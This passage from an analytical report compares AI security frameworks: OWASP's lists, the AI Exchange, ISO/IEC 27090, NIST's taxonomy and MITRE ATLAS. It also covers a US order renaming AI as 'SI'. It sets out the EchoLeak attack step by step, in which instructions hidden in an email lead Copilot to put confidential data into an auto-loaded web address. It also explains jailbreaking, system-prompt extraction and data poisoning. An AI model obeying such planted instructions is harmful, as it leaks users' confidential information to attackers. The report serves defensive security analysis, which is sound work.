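OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". In a passage that Infosecurity Magazine quotes, it argues that security teams fight this attack so hard that few clean exploits reach a public database. This may be right, but the incident data can't confirm it. The count would also be low if the risk were smaller than practitioners think, or if vulnerability databases were a poor place to look for it. A company whose chatbot follows instructions in a malicious email has little reason to report that to a database of software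 flaws. Someone could also use the same argument to dismiss contrary evidence about any other popular entry. A better test would compare teams with strong defenses to teams without them.

Advait Patel, a security engineer whom ReversingLabs interviewed, sees the vote as a measure of what practitioners worry about and the incident data as a measure of what has caused harm. The data is a weaker measure of harm than he suggests, because researchers often report a vulnerability before anyone has exploited it.

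A weighted average of ranks would not produce OWASP's final order. Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second. An entry that came second on both measures would score 2. Prompt injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh on incidents, would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5 and lose first place. OWASP must therefore have used something finer than ranks, such as vote totals, or adjusted for the defense effect.

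Some of the people and companies behind the list sell protection against the risks on it. The list's founder, Steve Wilson, is an executive at the security company Exabeam, and the new sponsors OWASP announced in September include F5 and WitnessAI, which sell AI security products. There is no sign that a sponsor paid for a risk's place on the list, and companies like these see many attacks firsthand. But people may well rate a problem higher if they work on it every day, and three-quarters of the ranking depends on such judgments.

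### The ten entries

| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions, including instructions hidden in images, audio or video |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Leaks of personal, confidential or proprietary data through the application |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | Damage a model can do because it has too many functions, permissions or too much autonomy |
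| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Compromised models, data or software from suppliers |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with training data or the model, including during fine-tuning |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Excessive use that disrupts the service, runs up costs or lets an attacker copy the model |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Wrong or unsupported output that is credible enough to influence a person, a program or an agent |
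| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Disclosure of instructions, tool descriptions and other material that users are not meant to see |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the databases from which an application retrieves text for the model |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Passing the model's output to other software without adequate checks |

OWASP explains each entry and gives attack scenarios and mitigations. It advises developers to counter excessive agency, for example, by giving a model fewer tools, with narrower functions and fewer permissions. Excessive agency rose three places on the list and unbounded consumption rose four, although Invicti calls excessive agency's rise the biggest.

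OWASP now treats unbounded consumption mainly as a problem of cost. A single request that costs an attacker little can make a reasoning model compute for a long time at the owner's expense, so limiting the number of requests is no longer enough. OWASP recommends spending caps and limits based on how much text the model processes.

In 2025, OWASP called hidden context exposure "system prompt leakage", after the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The new name also covers retrieved policy documents, descriptions of the model's tools and anything else the application adds that the user isn't shown. OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover all of it, so putting a password in the hidden instructions is a mistake even if nobody has extracted it.

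Improper output handling fell furthest in the ranking, although OWASP widened its scope. It now explicitly covers, for example, a chat window that automatically loads images from web addresses in the model's answer. An attacker who can influence the answer can put stolen data in such an address, and the window sends the data to the attacker when it tries to load the image.

### What ten ranks can and cannot express

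OWASP calls its list an awareness document for developers, data scientists and security experts. Its ten entries are few enough to remember, and their ranking gives a team without an AI security specialist a reasonable place to start.

However, the ranking doesn't show how much more serious one threat is than another. Prompt injection might be ten times as serious as sensitive information disclosure, or only slightly more serious. One ranking also can't fit every application. For a museum chatbot that can only answer questions about opening hours, excessive agency hardly matters, but misinformation matters a good deal. The priorities would be different for a coding agent that can change a bank's payment software.

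The list always has ten entries, so OWASP can add one only by removing or merging another. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* recounts that the 2025 edition dropped model theft and added entries for system prompt leakage and for vector and embedding weaknesses. Copying a model through repeated queries now comes under unbounded consumption, but stealing the weights from a server has no entry of its own. In 2026 OWASP kept all ten categories and broadened several.

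The entries also describe different kinds of things. Prompt injection is a method of attack, sensitive information disclosure is a result, excessive agency is a design weakness, and a vector database is a component. One incident can therefore fall under several entries. For example, an email assistant that obeys a hidden command and forwards confidential messages to a stranger involves prompt injection, excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure. Anyone classifying the incident has to choose one entry or count it three times, and the choice matters more now that the counts influence the ranking.

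An entry's code follows its rank, so LLM03 meant supply chain in 2025 and means excessive agency in 2026. A citation therefore needs the year, which OWASP adds to the code, as in LLM03:2026.

Some vendors give the list a higher status than OWASP does. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes it and the companion list for agents as security standards that teams use to document risk for auditors and boards. A team can arrange its records under the ten headings, but an auditor would need another document to judge whether the team's controls were good enough.

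### More lists from the same project

OWASP's GenAI Security Project publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications and the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The entries in the agentic list run from ASI01 to ASI10. OWASP released the first edition of that list, labeled 2026, on December 9, 2025.

In its 2026 language model list, OWASP explicitly separated the scope of that list from that of its agent list. The language model list covers models that serve as components of an application, and the agent list covers models that use tools, retain information from earlier sessions and cause effects in other systems. For example, a model that drafts a reply for a customer service employee falls under the first list, while one that issues the refund itself and retains the customer's details for the next week falls under the second. Real Python gives goal hijacking and rogue agents as examples of risks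 in the agent list that have no equivalent in a single exchange with a chatbot.

The boundary is useful, but the two lists still overlap considerably. Excessive agency is on the component list, yet a model can hardly have excessive agency unless it can act, so OWASP refers readers from that entry, and from the one on unbounded consumption, to the agent list. An organization that runs agents needs both lists.

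A third list has 21 entries, DSGAI01 to DSGAI21, on security risks to the data that generative AI systems use and produce. OWASP announced its report on these risks in March 2026, according to AI Era's reference page *OWASP*. Judging by their subjects, the list overlaps with at least three entries on the language model list: sensitive information disclosure, poisoning, and vector and embedding weaknesses.

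OWASP also has a list for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to outside tools and data. Each new connection adds a place where a model reads text that an attacker might control. In February 2026, OWASP published a practical guide for developers who build MCP servers.

OWASP introduced a maturity framework for agent security in June 2026. In September it announced a directory of security products, a crosswalk to other frameworks, and the Agent Control Standard, which someone else had developed and donated. OWASP also has a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities.

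A company whose customer service agent uses MCP to search customer records could reasonably consult OWASP's lists for language models, agents, data and MCP. If an attacker plants a malicious instruction in a customer record, the company may find relevant advice in all four. Each list makes sense for its own audience, but OWASP leaves the company to work out how the lists relate to each other.

### The AI Exchange

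The OWASP AI Exchange is a separate project with its own leaders. It covers all kinds of AI, while the GenAI Security Project covers generative AI. Akto, a security company, advises organizations with analytical AI to use the Exchange, and those with generative AI to use both. The maker of the AI virus scanner would find little in the Top 10 for LLM Applications that applies to its product, but the Exchange covers evasion and model theft directly.

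The Exchange is one long document rather than a set of lists. OWASP's *AI Exchange* home page gives the document's length as 384 pages, and OWASP credits 83 people from 25 countries. According to OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter*, the Exchange is meant to "drive standards", not set one. Anyone may copy the text without giving credit.

Threats appear in the Exchange according to where and how the attack takes place:

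- Input threats are attacks through crafted inputs to a system in use. They include evasion, prompt injection, the extraction of sensitive data, copying a model through queries, and resource exhaustion.
- Development-time threats are attacks on the development environment or the supply chain, such as poisoning and leaks of training data.
- Runtime conventional threats are other attacks on a system in operation, such as taking the model from a server. They also include output injection, in which a model's output carries an ordinary attack, such as malicious code, into another program.

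Other chapters cover general controls, testing and privacy.

This arrangement lists model theft in three places, as OWASP pointed out in an earlier version. A thief can take the model from its developer or from the server that runs it, or reconstruct it from answers to queries. The repetition is useful because the controls differ. The developer can restrict access to its files in the first case, secure the server in the second, and limit queries in the third.

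Impact has a smaller role than in NIST's taxonomy, where it provides the main headings. In slides from February 2024 by van der Veer, the Exchange's founder, each threat has a letter for what it harms: the confidentiality of training data, the model's behavior, intellectual property, availability or the confidentiality of inputs. A reader interested only in availability has to search the whole diagram for its letter.

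Controls in the Exchange have short names starting with a hash sign, such as #RATE LIMIT and #MONITOR USE, and each has its own permanent web link. OWASP's *Input threats* applies several of them to input attacks in general. One is #OBSCURE CONFIDENCE, which hides how certain a model is of its answer. The malware author would learn much more if the virus scanner reported that a file was "62% likely to be malicious" than if it gave only a verdict, because the percentage would show whether each small change helped.

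According to the same chapter, restricting access and output helps little if the attacker can practice on the same model, or a similar one, elsewhere. OWASP therefore also counts protection against model theft as a control on input attacks, since many of them become much easier with access to the model's internals. This dependency is hard to show in a table of ten risks.

The charter cites "confusion" as a reason for aligning AI security documents, including OWASP's own. Yet OWASP now explains prompt injection in both the Exchange and the Top 10 for LLM Applications. A developer who finds one explanation has little reason to suspect that the other exists.

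### What ISO/IEC 27090 contains

ISO/IEC 27090:2026 covers security threats and compromises "specific to" AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2026). It is for organizations of any type or size that develop or use such systems. It is meant to help them understand the consequences of these threats throughout a system's life cycle, and it describes how to detect and mitigate the threats.

*ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on the independent website ISO27001security, describes the standard's contents. One main clause covers applying information security in general, the next covers how attackers can compromise AI systems, and a third covers mitigations and how they interact with threats and with each other. The annexes match attacks to life cycle stages and assets, describe AI versions of conventional attacks, and cover federated learning.

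The standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion (which recovers information about the training data from the model), model stealing, prompt injection and output injection. It describes each threat, the consequences of an attack, and how to detect and mitigate it. The format is close to that of an OWASP entry, but the standard doesn't rank the threats or limit the list to a fixed number.

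An organization can't be certified against ISO/IEC 27090 because the standard offers information and advice rather than requirements that an auditor can check. A supplier that advertises an "ISO/IEC 27090 certificate" is claiming something the standard doesn't provide for. ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, its counterpart for AI, do contain such requirements, so organizations can be certified against them.

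Unlike every OWASP document, the standard costs money. In June 2026 the German standards institute DIN listed the final draft from 233.60 euros (ISO/IEC, 2026). That is a small sum for a bank, but it discourages casual readers and makes it harder for outsiders to check claims about the text.

ISO27001security criticizes the standard for focusing on deliberate attacks and largely disregarding insiders and accidents such as design flaws and bugs. It also finds the standard's emphasis on detection odd, because many general-purpose controls work without detecting anything. Encryption, for example, protects a stolen file even if nobody notices the theft.

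### From the 2022 start to publication

A working group on security controls in the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for information security started work on the standard in 2022. The title changed several times before publication. The table omits the opening words, "Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence", and shortens "artificial intelligence systems" to "AI systems".

| Date | Stage | Title |
|---|---|---|
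| March 2024 | Comments on the committee draft close | Guidance for addressing security threats and failures in AI systems |
| April 2025 | Draft goes out for public comment | Guidance for addressing security threats to AI systems |
| July 2025 | Comment period on the draft closes | Guidance for addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems |
| March 2026 | Final draft | Unchanged |
| June 2026 | Final draft on sale in Germany | Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems |
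| October 14, 2026 | Publication | Unchanged |

The most significant change is the removal of "failures" from the title. A system can fail without an attacker, but a compromise normally implies one, so the final title describes the contents better. When the standard was a draft, ISO27001security complained that "failures" was unclear and could mean vulnerabilities, failed controls, incidents or something else. It made the same complaint about "threats", which the committee kept.

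The committee also narrowed the scope. The version ISO/IEC circulated in 2024 covered threats and failures "in" AI systems, while the published one covers only threats and compromises specific to AI systems. A flood of traffic that would bring down any website is therefore outside the main subject unless it exploits something particular to AI.

Removing "Guidance for" from the title could lead people who know the standard only by its title to think it now sets requirements. The standard still only offers advice, since its stated aim is still to provide information. DIN's German title for the June 2026 draft still included the words for "guidance" and "failures", which were no longer in the English title.

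### Did the AI Exchange shape the standard?

OWASP states on its home page that the AI Exchange "shaped" ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act. In another description of the project, OWASP says it contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 and 50 to the AI Act standard.

There is good evidence that the Exchange's founder, Rob van der Veer, took part in the work on ISO/IEC 27090. OWASP's *Connect with us* page lists him as a member of the standard's working group. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, an internal message to OWASP's board in February 2025, van der Veer (2025) reported success in contributing the Exchange's security framework to the standard. His account is first-hand, but he had an interest in the result, and the same message proposed a press campaign.

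In an earlier message, *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, van der Veer (2024) told the board that OWASP had become an official partner of CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, which worked with ISO on ISO/IEC 27090. Until then, OWASP's involvement had depended entirely on van der Veer's seat as a representative of the Netherlands. Some participants had asked about OWASP's status and did not always take it seriously. Because the formal partnership was with the European bodies, OWASP's route to ISO was partly indirect.

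The whole public draft of 2025 had 46 pages, according to the sales listing for ISO/IEC (2025). Even allowing for different page sizes, the committee can't have adopted all 70 contributed pages unchanged. It must have selected from them or condensed them heavily, so the 70-page figure is a poor measure of how much material it used.

The threat names are another clue. The table compares the threats ISO27001security lists for the standard with those in van der Veer's February 2024 slides and in NIST's 2025 index.

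| ISO/IEC 27090 | AI Exchange, February 2024 | NIST, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data and model poisoning | Training data poisoning, runtime model poisoning | Data poisoning, model poisoning |
| Evasion | Evasion | Evasion |
| Membership inference | Membership inference | Membership inference |
| Model inversion | Model inversion | Reconstruction is the closest entry |
| Model stealing | Model theft | Model extraction |
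| Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| Output injection | Output contains injection attack | No entry of that name |

Most of these terms were common in research on adversarial machine learning, so the matches are weak evidence that the standard drew on the Exchange. Output injection is stronger evidence, because both list this conventional attack that passes through a model, while NIST's index has no heading for it. The committee could still have arrived at it independently of the Exchange, since OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications covers much the same problem under the name "improper output handling".

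Van der Veer may also have influenced ISO/IEC 27090 independently of the Exchange. The standard draws on ISO/IEC 5338, which covers the life cycle of AI systems, and van der Veer was the lead author of ISO/IEC 5338.

The Exchange therefore very likely contributed material, and it plausibly influenced the choice of threats. "Shaped" is a fair word if it means only that. There is not enough evidence to call the Exchange the main source, and nearly all of the direct testimony comes from OWASP. Akto repeats the figure of 70 pages, but also applies it to ISO/IEC 27091, a companion standard on AI privacy, for which OWASP's description gives no number. Comparing the committee's drafts from before and after the contributions would settle the question.

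The Exchange's terms let the committee use its text without credit, so readers can't tell which passages of the standard came from the Exchange. If the Exchange and ISO/IEC 27090 recommend the same control against model theft, the two recommendations may not be independent.

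## Where do the documents conflict, and what do they miss?

Two publishers can describe the same attack accurately but name it differently or put it under different headings. The public case of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, makes these differences easier to see. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, chats and files. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities.

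### EchoLeak in each scheme

Researchers at the security company Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, which made it public in June 2025. In outline, the attack worked like this:

1. An attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions meant for Copilot.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
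3. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential information into a web address in its answer.
4. The program displaying the answer loaded that address automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

The employee didn't have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported that no customers had been affected.

Each scheme has entries for at least part of this attack. The matches below are based on the entries' names and descriptions, and another analyst might choose some differently. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a comparison from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists the ATLAS codes used here, but MITRE may since have added techniques that fit more closely.

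| Scheme | Entries that fit EchoLeak | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | Indirect prompt injection (.015), under privacy; compromising connected resources (.039) or leaking information from user interactions (.036) | The program that loaded the web address, and the order of the steps |
| ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070), LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) | The design mistakes that let the attacker's steps succeed |
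| OWASP list for language models, 2026 | Prompt injection (LLM01), sensitive information disclosure (LLM02), improper output handling (LLM10) | The order of the steps, and what the attacker had to know or control |
| OWASP list for agents | Goal hijacking, if Copilot counts as an agent | The leak itself |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Prompt injection, output injection | The connection between the two, which are in separate chapters |
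| ISO/IEC 27090 | Prompt injection, output injection | Any distinction between direct and indirect injection, at least in the public list of threats |

"RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. The attacker's email entered Copilot's answer this way.

The fourth step matters most for a developer. If the program hadn't loaded the address automatically, Copilot would have written a strange answer, but the information would probably have stayed inside the company. OWASP and ISO/IEC both have an entry for unsafe output, but NIST's index doesn't. A team that worked only from the index might make its model more resistant to malicious emails without ever checking how the chat window handles the model's output.

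ATLAS is the best of these for reconstructing the attack because its three techniques follow the order the attacker used them. But the techniques describe only the attacker's actions, and an engineer also needs to know the developer's mistakes.

Two careful analysts could file the same EchoLeak incident under different codes in NIST's index. Judging by the codes' names, .036 fits if the secret came from the employee's conversations with Copilot, and .039 fits if it came from a connected mailbox or file store. EchoLeak could expose secrets from either source.

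None of the entries identifies who could fix the flaw. Microsoft's customers couldn't change how Copilot assembled or displayed its answers, so even a customer that had followed all of OWASP's advice to developers would have had to wait for Microsoft. The vulnerability catalog does list the product and its maker, so an incident record should probably include the CVE number as well as the type of attack.

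### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and the attacker is usually the user. For example, a user might persuade a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon by presenting the request as part of a story. In EchoLeak, the user was the victim. Copilot was allowed to read internal documents and answer questions about them, but it took instructions from a stranger.

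Publishers disagree about how the two attacks are related. The table includes a taxonomy designed to help companies estimate financial losses from AI (Huwyler, 2025, *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*).

| Scheme | How it treats the two attacks |
|---|---|
| ATLAS | Separate techniques, AML.T0051 for prompt injection and AML.T0054 for jailbreaking |
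| OWASP list for language models, 2025 | Jailbreaking is "a form of prompt injection" |
| NIST index, 2025 | No entry named jailbreaking; the nearest is prompt injection (.018), under misuse |
| Kiribuchi and colleagues | One attack type, prompt injection, which covers both ATLAS techniques |
| Huwyler | Two separate threats, both in a group called "Misuse" |

Suppose a company's logs for one month contain 40 attempts by users to get forbidden answers from a chatbot and two malicious emails aimed at an assistant. Under OWASP's definition, the company had 42 attempted prompt injections. An analyst using ATLAS could report two prompt injections and 40 jailbreaks. Both reports are correct, but a manager who compared the 42 with another company's ATLAS count of two prompt injections would draw the wrong conclusion about which company attackers target more.

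The two attacks also need partly different controls. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about weapons, but this does little against an email containing instructions to summarize a confidential contract. Keeping retrieved text separate from trusted instructions helps against the email, but not when the user is the attacker.

OWASP's choice is still defensible because both attacks use text to make a model do something its developer didn't want, and a single email can combine them. MITRE's separate codes allow for this, since an attacker can use several techniques in one operation. But MITRE's separation is more useful for counting incidents and choosing controls. A team that prefers OWASP's broad term can get most of that benefit by recording who wrote the malicious text and whether the attacker was trying to get around a safety rule.

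### The same word for different things

"Prompt injection" and other terms, such as "misuse", have both broad and narrow meanings. In NIST's taxonomy, misuse is an attacker's goal of getting around protections against harmful uses, and prompt injection is the only attack class under it. Huwyler defines misuse as "scenarios where AI systems are utilized for unintended, unethical, or malicious purposes", which covers deepfakes, disinformation campaigns and employees' unapproved use of AI tools.

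An employee who pastes a contract into an unapproved chatbot has committed misuse in Huwyler's sense, but NIST's taxonomy doesn't cover the case because there is no attacker. The two taxonomies also classify EchoLeak differently. It counts as misuse in Huwyler's, which groups prompt injection under misuse, but an analyst using NIST's index would put it under privacy because the attacker wanted information.

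Huwyler classified 81 of 133 incidents (61%) as misuse. A count under NIST's "misuse" heading would leave out most deepfakes, so the two figures would not be comparable.

### Different words for the same thing

Publishers have at least four names for getting a model to reveal its developer's hidden instructions. NIST's index has "prompt extraction" (.035), and ATLAS has "Extract LLM System Prompt" (AML.T0056). OWASP's names are "system prompt leakage" in 2025 and "hidden context exposure" in 2026.

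Attacks with similar names can have different meanings. In their comparison of attack types, Kiribuchi and colleagues match "prompt stealing" to NIST's class for data extraction (.038), but they put NIST's "prompt extraction" under prompt injection.

ATLAS's "LLM Data Leakage" seems to describe EchoLeak well. Kiribuchi and colleagues match that technique to the extraction of training data, which they match in turn to NIST's .038. But EchoLeak put information in employees' current emails and files at risk, and there is no reason to think Microsoft had trained the model on it. Anyone who used these two matches to translate the ATLAS code into a NIST code would choose the wrong class.

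Kiribuchi and colleagues also say that indirect prompt injection (.015) and misaligned outputs (.027) are the same attack, which NIST describes in terms of different goals. The two entries do overlap, because an attacker can use an indirect injection to produce a misaligned output. But they aren't identical, because NIST lists misaligned outputs only under integrity, while an indirect injection can also target privacy, as EchoLeak did.

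### When "AI" became "SI"

*Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, creates a much larger pair of synonyms. It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) gives the order's number as 14434.

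The order changed the name but not the legal definition. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), published in Newsweek on December 6, reports that the order defines SI as "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing statute. That statute covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". An ordinary spam filter or virus scanner can meet that definition.

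According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts old rules, contracts and grants. The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the statutory one. That period ended on November 28. A week later, Giella still gave the old definition, which could change if Congress acts on a proposal.

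Agencies have mostly complied, though unevenly. According to an internal cable reported in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026), the State Department applied the new term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but kept legal language and historical records unchanged. Yet Giella found a State Department page that calls an initiative an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. Half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement had "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", so a company that sells to both the federal and California governments will see both terms.

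Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, calls this a terminology challenge for governance programs. In security documents, the challenge is mostly one of search and citation:

- A search for "AI security" may miss new federal documents, and a search for "SI security" will miss nearly everything from ISO/IEC and OWASP. ISO/IEC 27090 came out two weeks after the order with "Artificial intelligence" in its title.
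- "SI" already had other meanings at NIST. It is the usual abbreviation for the International System of Units, and in SP 800-53 it is the code for a family of controls called System and Information Integrity. A search for "SI-3" finds a control against malicious code.
- A page can change its title without changing its subject. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is a nine-year-old topic page that NIST last modified on September 30, the day after the order. A citation with the page's old title no longer matches what a reader finds there.
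- One document can contain both terms. The abstract of the November 2026 draft by Vassilev and colleagues refers to "SI systems", but the keywords on its web page still include "artificial intelligence" and not "super intelligence".

According to NIST's bulletin, the draft's two indexes are now called the "SI Attacks Taxonomy Index" and the "Agentic SI Attacks Taxonomy index". This makes the headings harder to find with old search terms. Attack names are less of a problem because "evasion", "poisoning" and "prompt injection" contain neither "AI" nor "SI", and neither do the prefixes "NISTAML" and "AML". Searching for an attack's name is therefore more reliable than searching for the technology's name.

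Reference lists should give each document's title as published, along with its number and date. Replacing "AI" with "SI" throughout a list would create references to documents that don't exist, such as an ISO/IEC standard on "Super Intelligence".

The new term is also ambiguous, because researchers and AI companies generally use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. A small company that runs a virus scanner could easily assume that advice on "the security of SI systems" is about such systems and skip it.

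### One broad entry or many narrow ones

Some documents agree on what an attack is but divide it differently. Huwyler defines poisoning as "the injection of malicious data or components into training sets or models" and divides it into eight threats. OWASP's list for language models has one entry for data and model poisoning.

Kiribuchi and colleagues list one attack type for data poisoning and match it to five NIST classes and at least five ATLAS entries. The classes and entries don't pair up one to one, because NIST mostly distinguishes attacks by how the attacker changes the data and what the attacker wants to achieve, while several of the ATLAS entries concern the attacker's route, such as compromising a data supplier. A single poisoning attack could therefore match two NIST classes and three ATLAS entries.

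Broad categories can hide differences between attacks. Suppose a supplier tells a bank that it tested its fraud detection model for "data poisoning". The supplier may have hired people to look for training examples with wrong labels. That can catch some attacks, but it will miss a clean-label backdoor, in which every label is correct. The bank can't tell from OWASP's category whether the supplier tested for clean-label backdoors, so it would have to ask specifically about that attack, which is NIST's class .021.

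Narrow entries are easy to convert into broad ones. Every clean-label backdoor, for example, is a case of poisoning. Converting a broad entry into a narrow one requires information that the broad entry doesn't contain, so a bank that receives reports under OWASP's headings and wants to file them under NIST's will have to go back to the original evidence.

### Where security ends and safety begins

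Conflicts over the boundary between security and safety are harder to settle than conflicts over names. Security in the narrow sense is about attackers, while safety also includes unintended harm.

NIST's own documents differ on whether to include failures that involve no attacker. Its attack taxonomy leaves them out, but its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a report on AI incidents, includes both attacks on AI systems and "harms that arise from misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions".

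Other publishers also differ on whether to cover failures without an attacker. Huwyler criticizes ATLAS for largely excluding such failures, including unfair decisions and drift, which he considers a greater operational risk in many cases. OWASP's list for language models includes misinformation, which can come from an ordinary mistake by the model. ISO/IEC dropped "failures" from the title of its standard.

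If Copilot showed an employee a colleague's salary because someone had set the file's permissions incorrectly, confidential information would have reached the wrong person through the same assistant as in EchoLeak. OWASP's entry for sensitive information disclosure fits both cases. NIST's attack taxonomy fits only EchoLeak, but NIST's report on incidents would include both.

Each boundary suits a different team. A team testing whether outsiders can break into a system needs a list of attacks, and a long list of ordinary malfunctions would get in the way. An incident response team needs the wider definition because it often doesn't know at first whether an attacker was involved. If its reporting form lists only types of attack, employees may not report a leak that later turns out to be an attack.

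The incident report came out of a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. The future work NIST lists includes updating its general incident response guidelines and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. The division of responsibilities mattered in EchoLeak because customers held the data but only Microsoft could fix the product.

### Attacks missing from NIST's taxonomy or ATLAS

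Some differences between documents are real omissions. To find them, Kiribuchi and colleagues listed 11 types of attack from the research literature and existing guidance, then compared the list with NIST's 2025 edition and ATLAS. They grouped attacks by technical method because grouping them by goal causes repetition.

One of the 11 types, gathering information about training data, has six variants, so counting each variant separately gives 16 attacks. Two of these have no match in NIST's index, and five have none in ATLAS.

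| Attack | What it involves | NIST, 2025 | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | Hiding malicious code in a model or its files | Missing | Present |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Training a finished model further for a harmful purpose | Missing | Missing |
| Attribute inference | Working out an unknown detail about a person in the training data | Present, as reconstruction | Missing |
| Property inference | Learning something about the training data as a whole | Present | Missing |
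| Prompt stealing | Obtaining someone else's prompt | Present, as data extraction | Missing |
| Rowhammer | Disturbing a computer's memory chips by accessing them rapidly | Present, as model extraction | Missing |

These results are useful as leads, but the counts of two and five depend heavily on what Kiribuchi and colleagues accepted as a match. They matched Rowhammer to NIST's model extraction class, even though its name doesn't refer to memory chips, but didn't match it to ATLAS's entry for extracting a model. They may have had a good reason, because ATLAS lists that entry under theft through a model's query interface, and Rowhammer attacks the hardware. Similarly, they accepted NIST's reconstruction class for three variants, including attribute inference, but accepted ATLAS's nearest equivalent for only the other two. A more generous reader could count both Rowhammer and attribute inference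 as present in ATLAS, which would reduce the number missing from five to three.

NIST's taxonomy omits code injection at least partly because it excludes conventional attacks, and code that runs when someone opens a file is a familiar problem in ordinary software. Adversarial fine-tuning is the most convincing gap, because it is specific to machine learning and Kiribuchi and colleagues found it in neither document.

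The comparison is also from 2025, and since then MITRE has added many techniques and NIST has released its new draft. A reader should search the current editions before relying on any row of the table.

In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in ATLAS on a larger scale. They collected 93 threats, with 26 from incidents in ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reported harms) and 55 from research papers. They also examined 854 software repositories for vulnerabilities. They used a system built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to extract from more than 300 articles the attackers' methods, the weaknesses they exploited and the stages of development they affected.

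Foundjem and colleagues report several threats that ATLAS does not cover, including stealing commercial language models through their query interfaces, leaks of data that a model has memorized, and a way of improving an attack step by step by asking the model to choose between two attempts.

The collection contains 93 threats, including 26 from ATLAS. The other 67 can't all be assumed missing from ATLAS, because a research paper can describe an attack that ATLAS already covers.

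At least two of the three examples also have close matches in ATLAS. In a comparison published earlier in 2025, Kiribuchi and colleagues list one ATLAS technique for extracting a model and another for data leakage from language models. The most likely explanation is a difference in level of detail. ATLAS may have lacked a specific technique for stealing a commercial language model but had a general one that covers it. An analyst could still label that attack with ATLAS, so it is a weak example of a gap. The attack that uses a model's own preferences is a better example, although MITRE could reasonably treat it as a new way to carry out an existing technique.

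The 26 incidents are also fewer than the 33 case studies that ATLAS had in September 2025. Foundjem and colleagues may have used an older release or only some of the cases, so a threat that seemed to be missing could have been in the case studies they didn't include.

Automated extraction let Foundjem and colleagues cover far more literature than a few people could read closely, but it can also introduce errors. If the software misses a match, the threat looks new. Their introduction gives GPT-2 as an example of a convolutional neural network, a design used mainly for images, although GPT-2 is a language model with a different design. That mistake doesn't invalidate the search, but it is a reason to check each supposed gap by hand before asking MITRE to fill it.

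### A taxonomy that covers everything

Huwyler tested coverage in the other direction. He tried to sort 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded between May 30 and November 17, 2025 into his nine threat groups, and all of them fit.

A taxonomy can easily score 100% if its groups are broad. Misuse can cover anything harmful that a person does with an AI system, and unreliable output can cover much of what a system does wrong by itself. These two groups contain 117 of the 133 incidents. A taxonomy that only separated incidents someone caused from incidents nobody caused would also score 100%, but it would be useless for choosing controls.

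Huwyler also designed the groups himself and reports no independent check of the classification. A stronger test would give the same incidents to several people who hadn't helped design the taxonomy and measure how often they chose the same group.

Huwyler's paper is also inconsistent about its results. In the methods section, he names unreliable outputs and bias as the most common failures. In the results, misuse is by far the most common, and he has to explain why there are so few cases of bias. The incidents suggest that many reported harms fall outside a narrow list of attacks, but they are poor evidence that his taxonomy classifies attacks better than ATLAS.

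### The 69.23% figure

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports in its abstract that "the NIST framework" leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed. This refers to the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, not NIST's attack taxonomy or its general Cybersecurity Framework, and the paper's table of results names the framework's Playbook, a companion document of suggested actions. The audit also covered ALTAI, the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI, and a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's data protection regulator.

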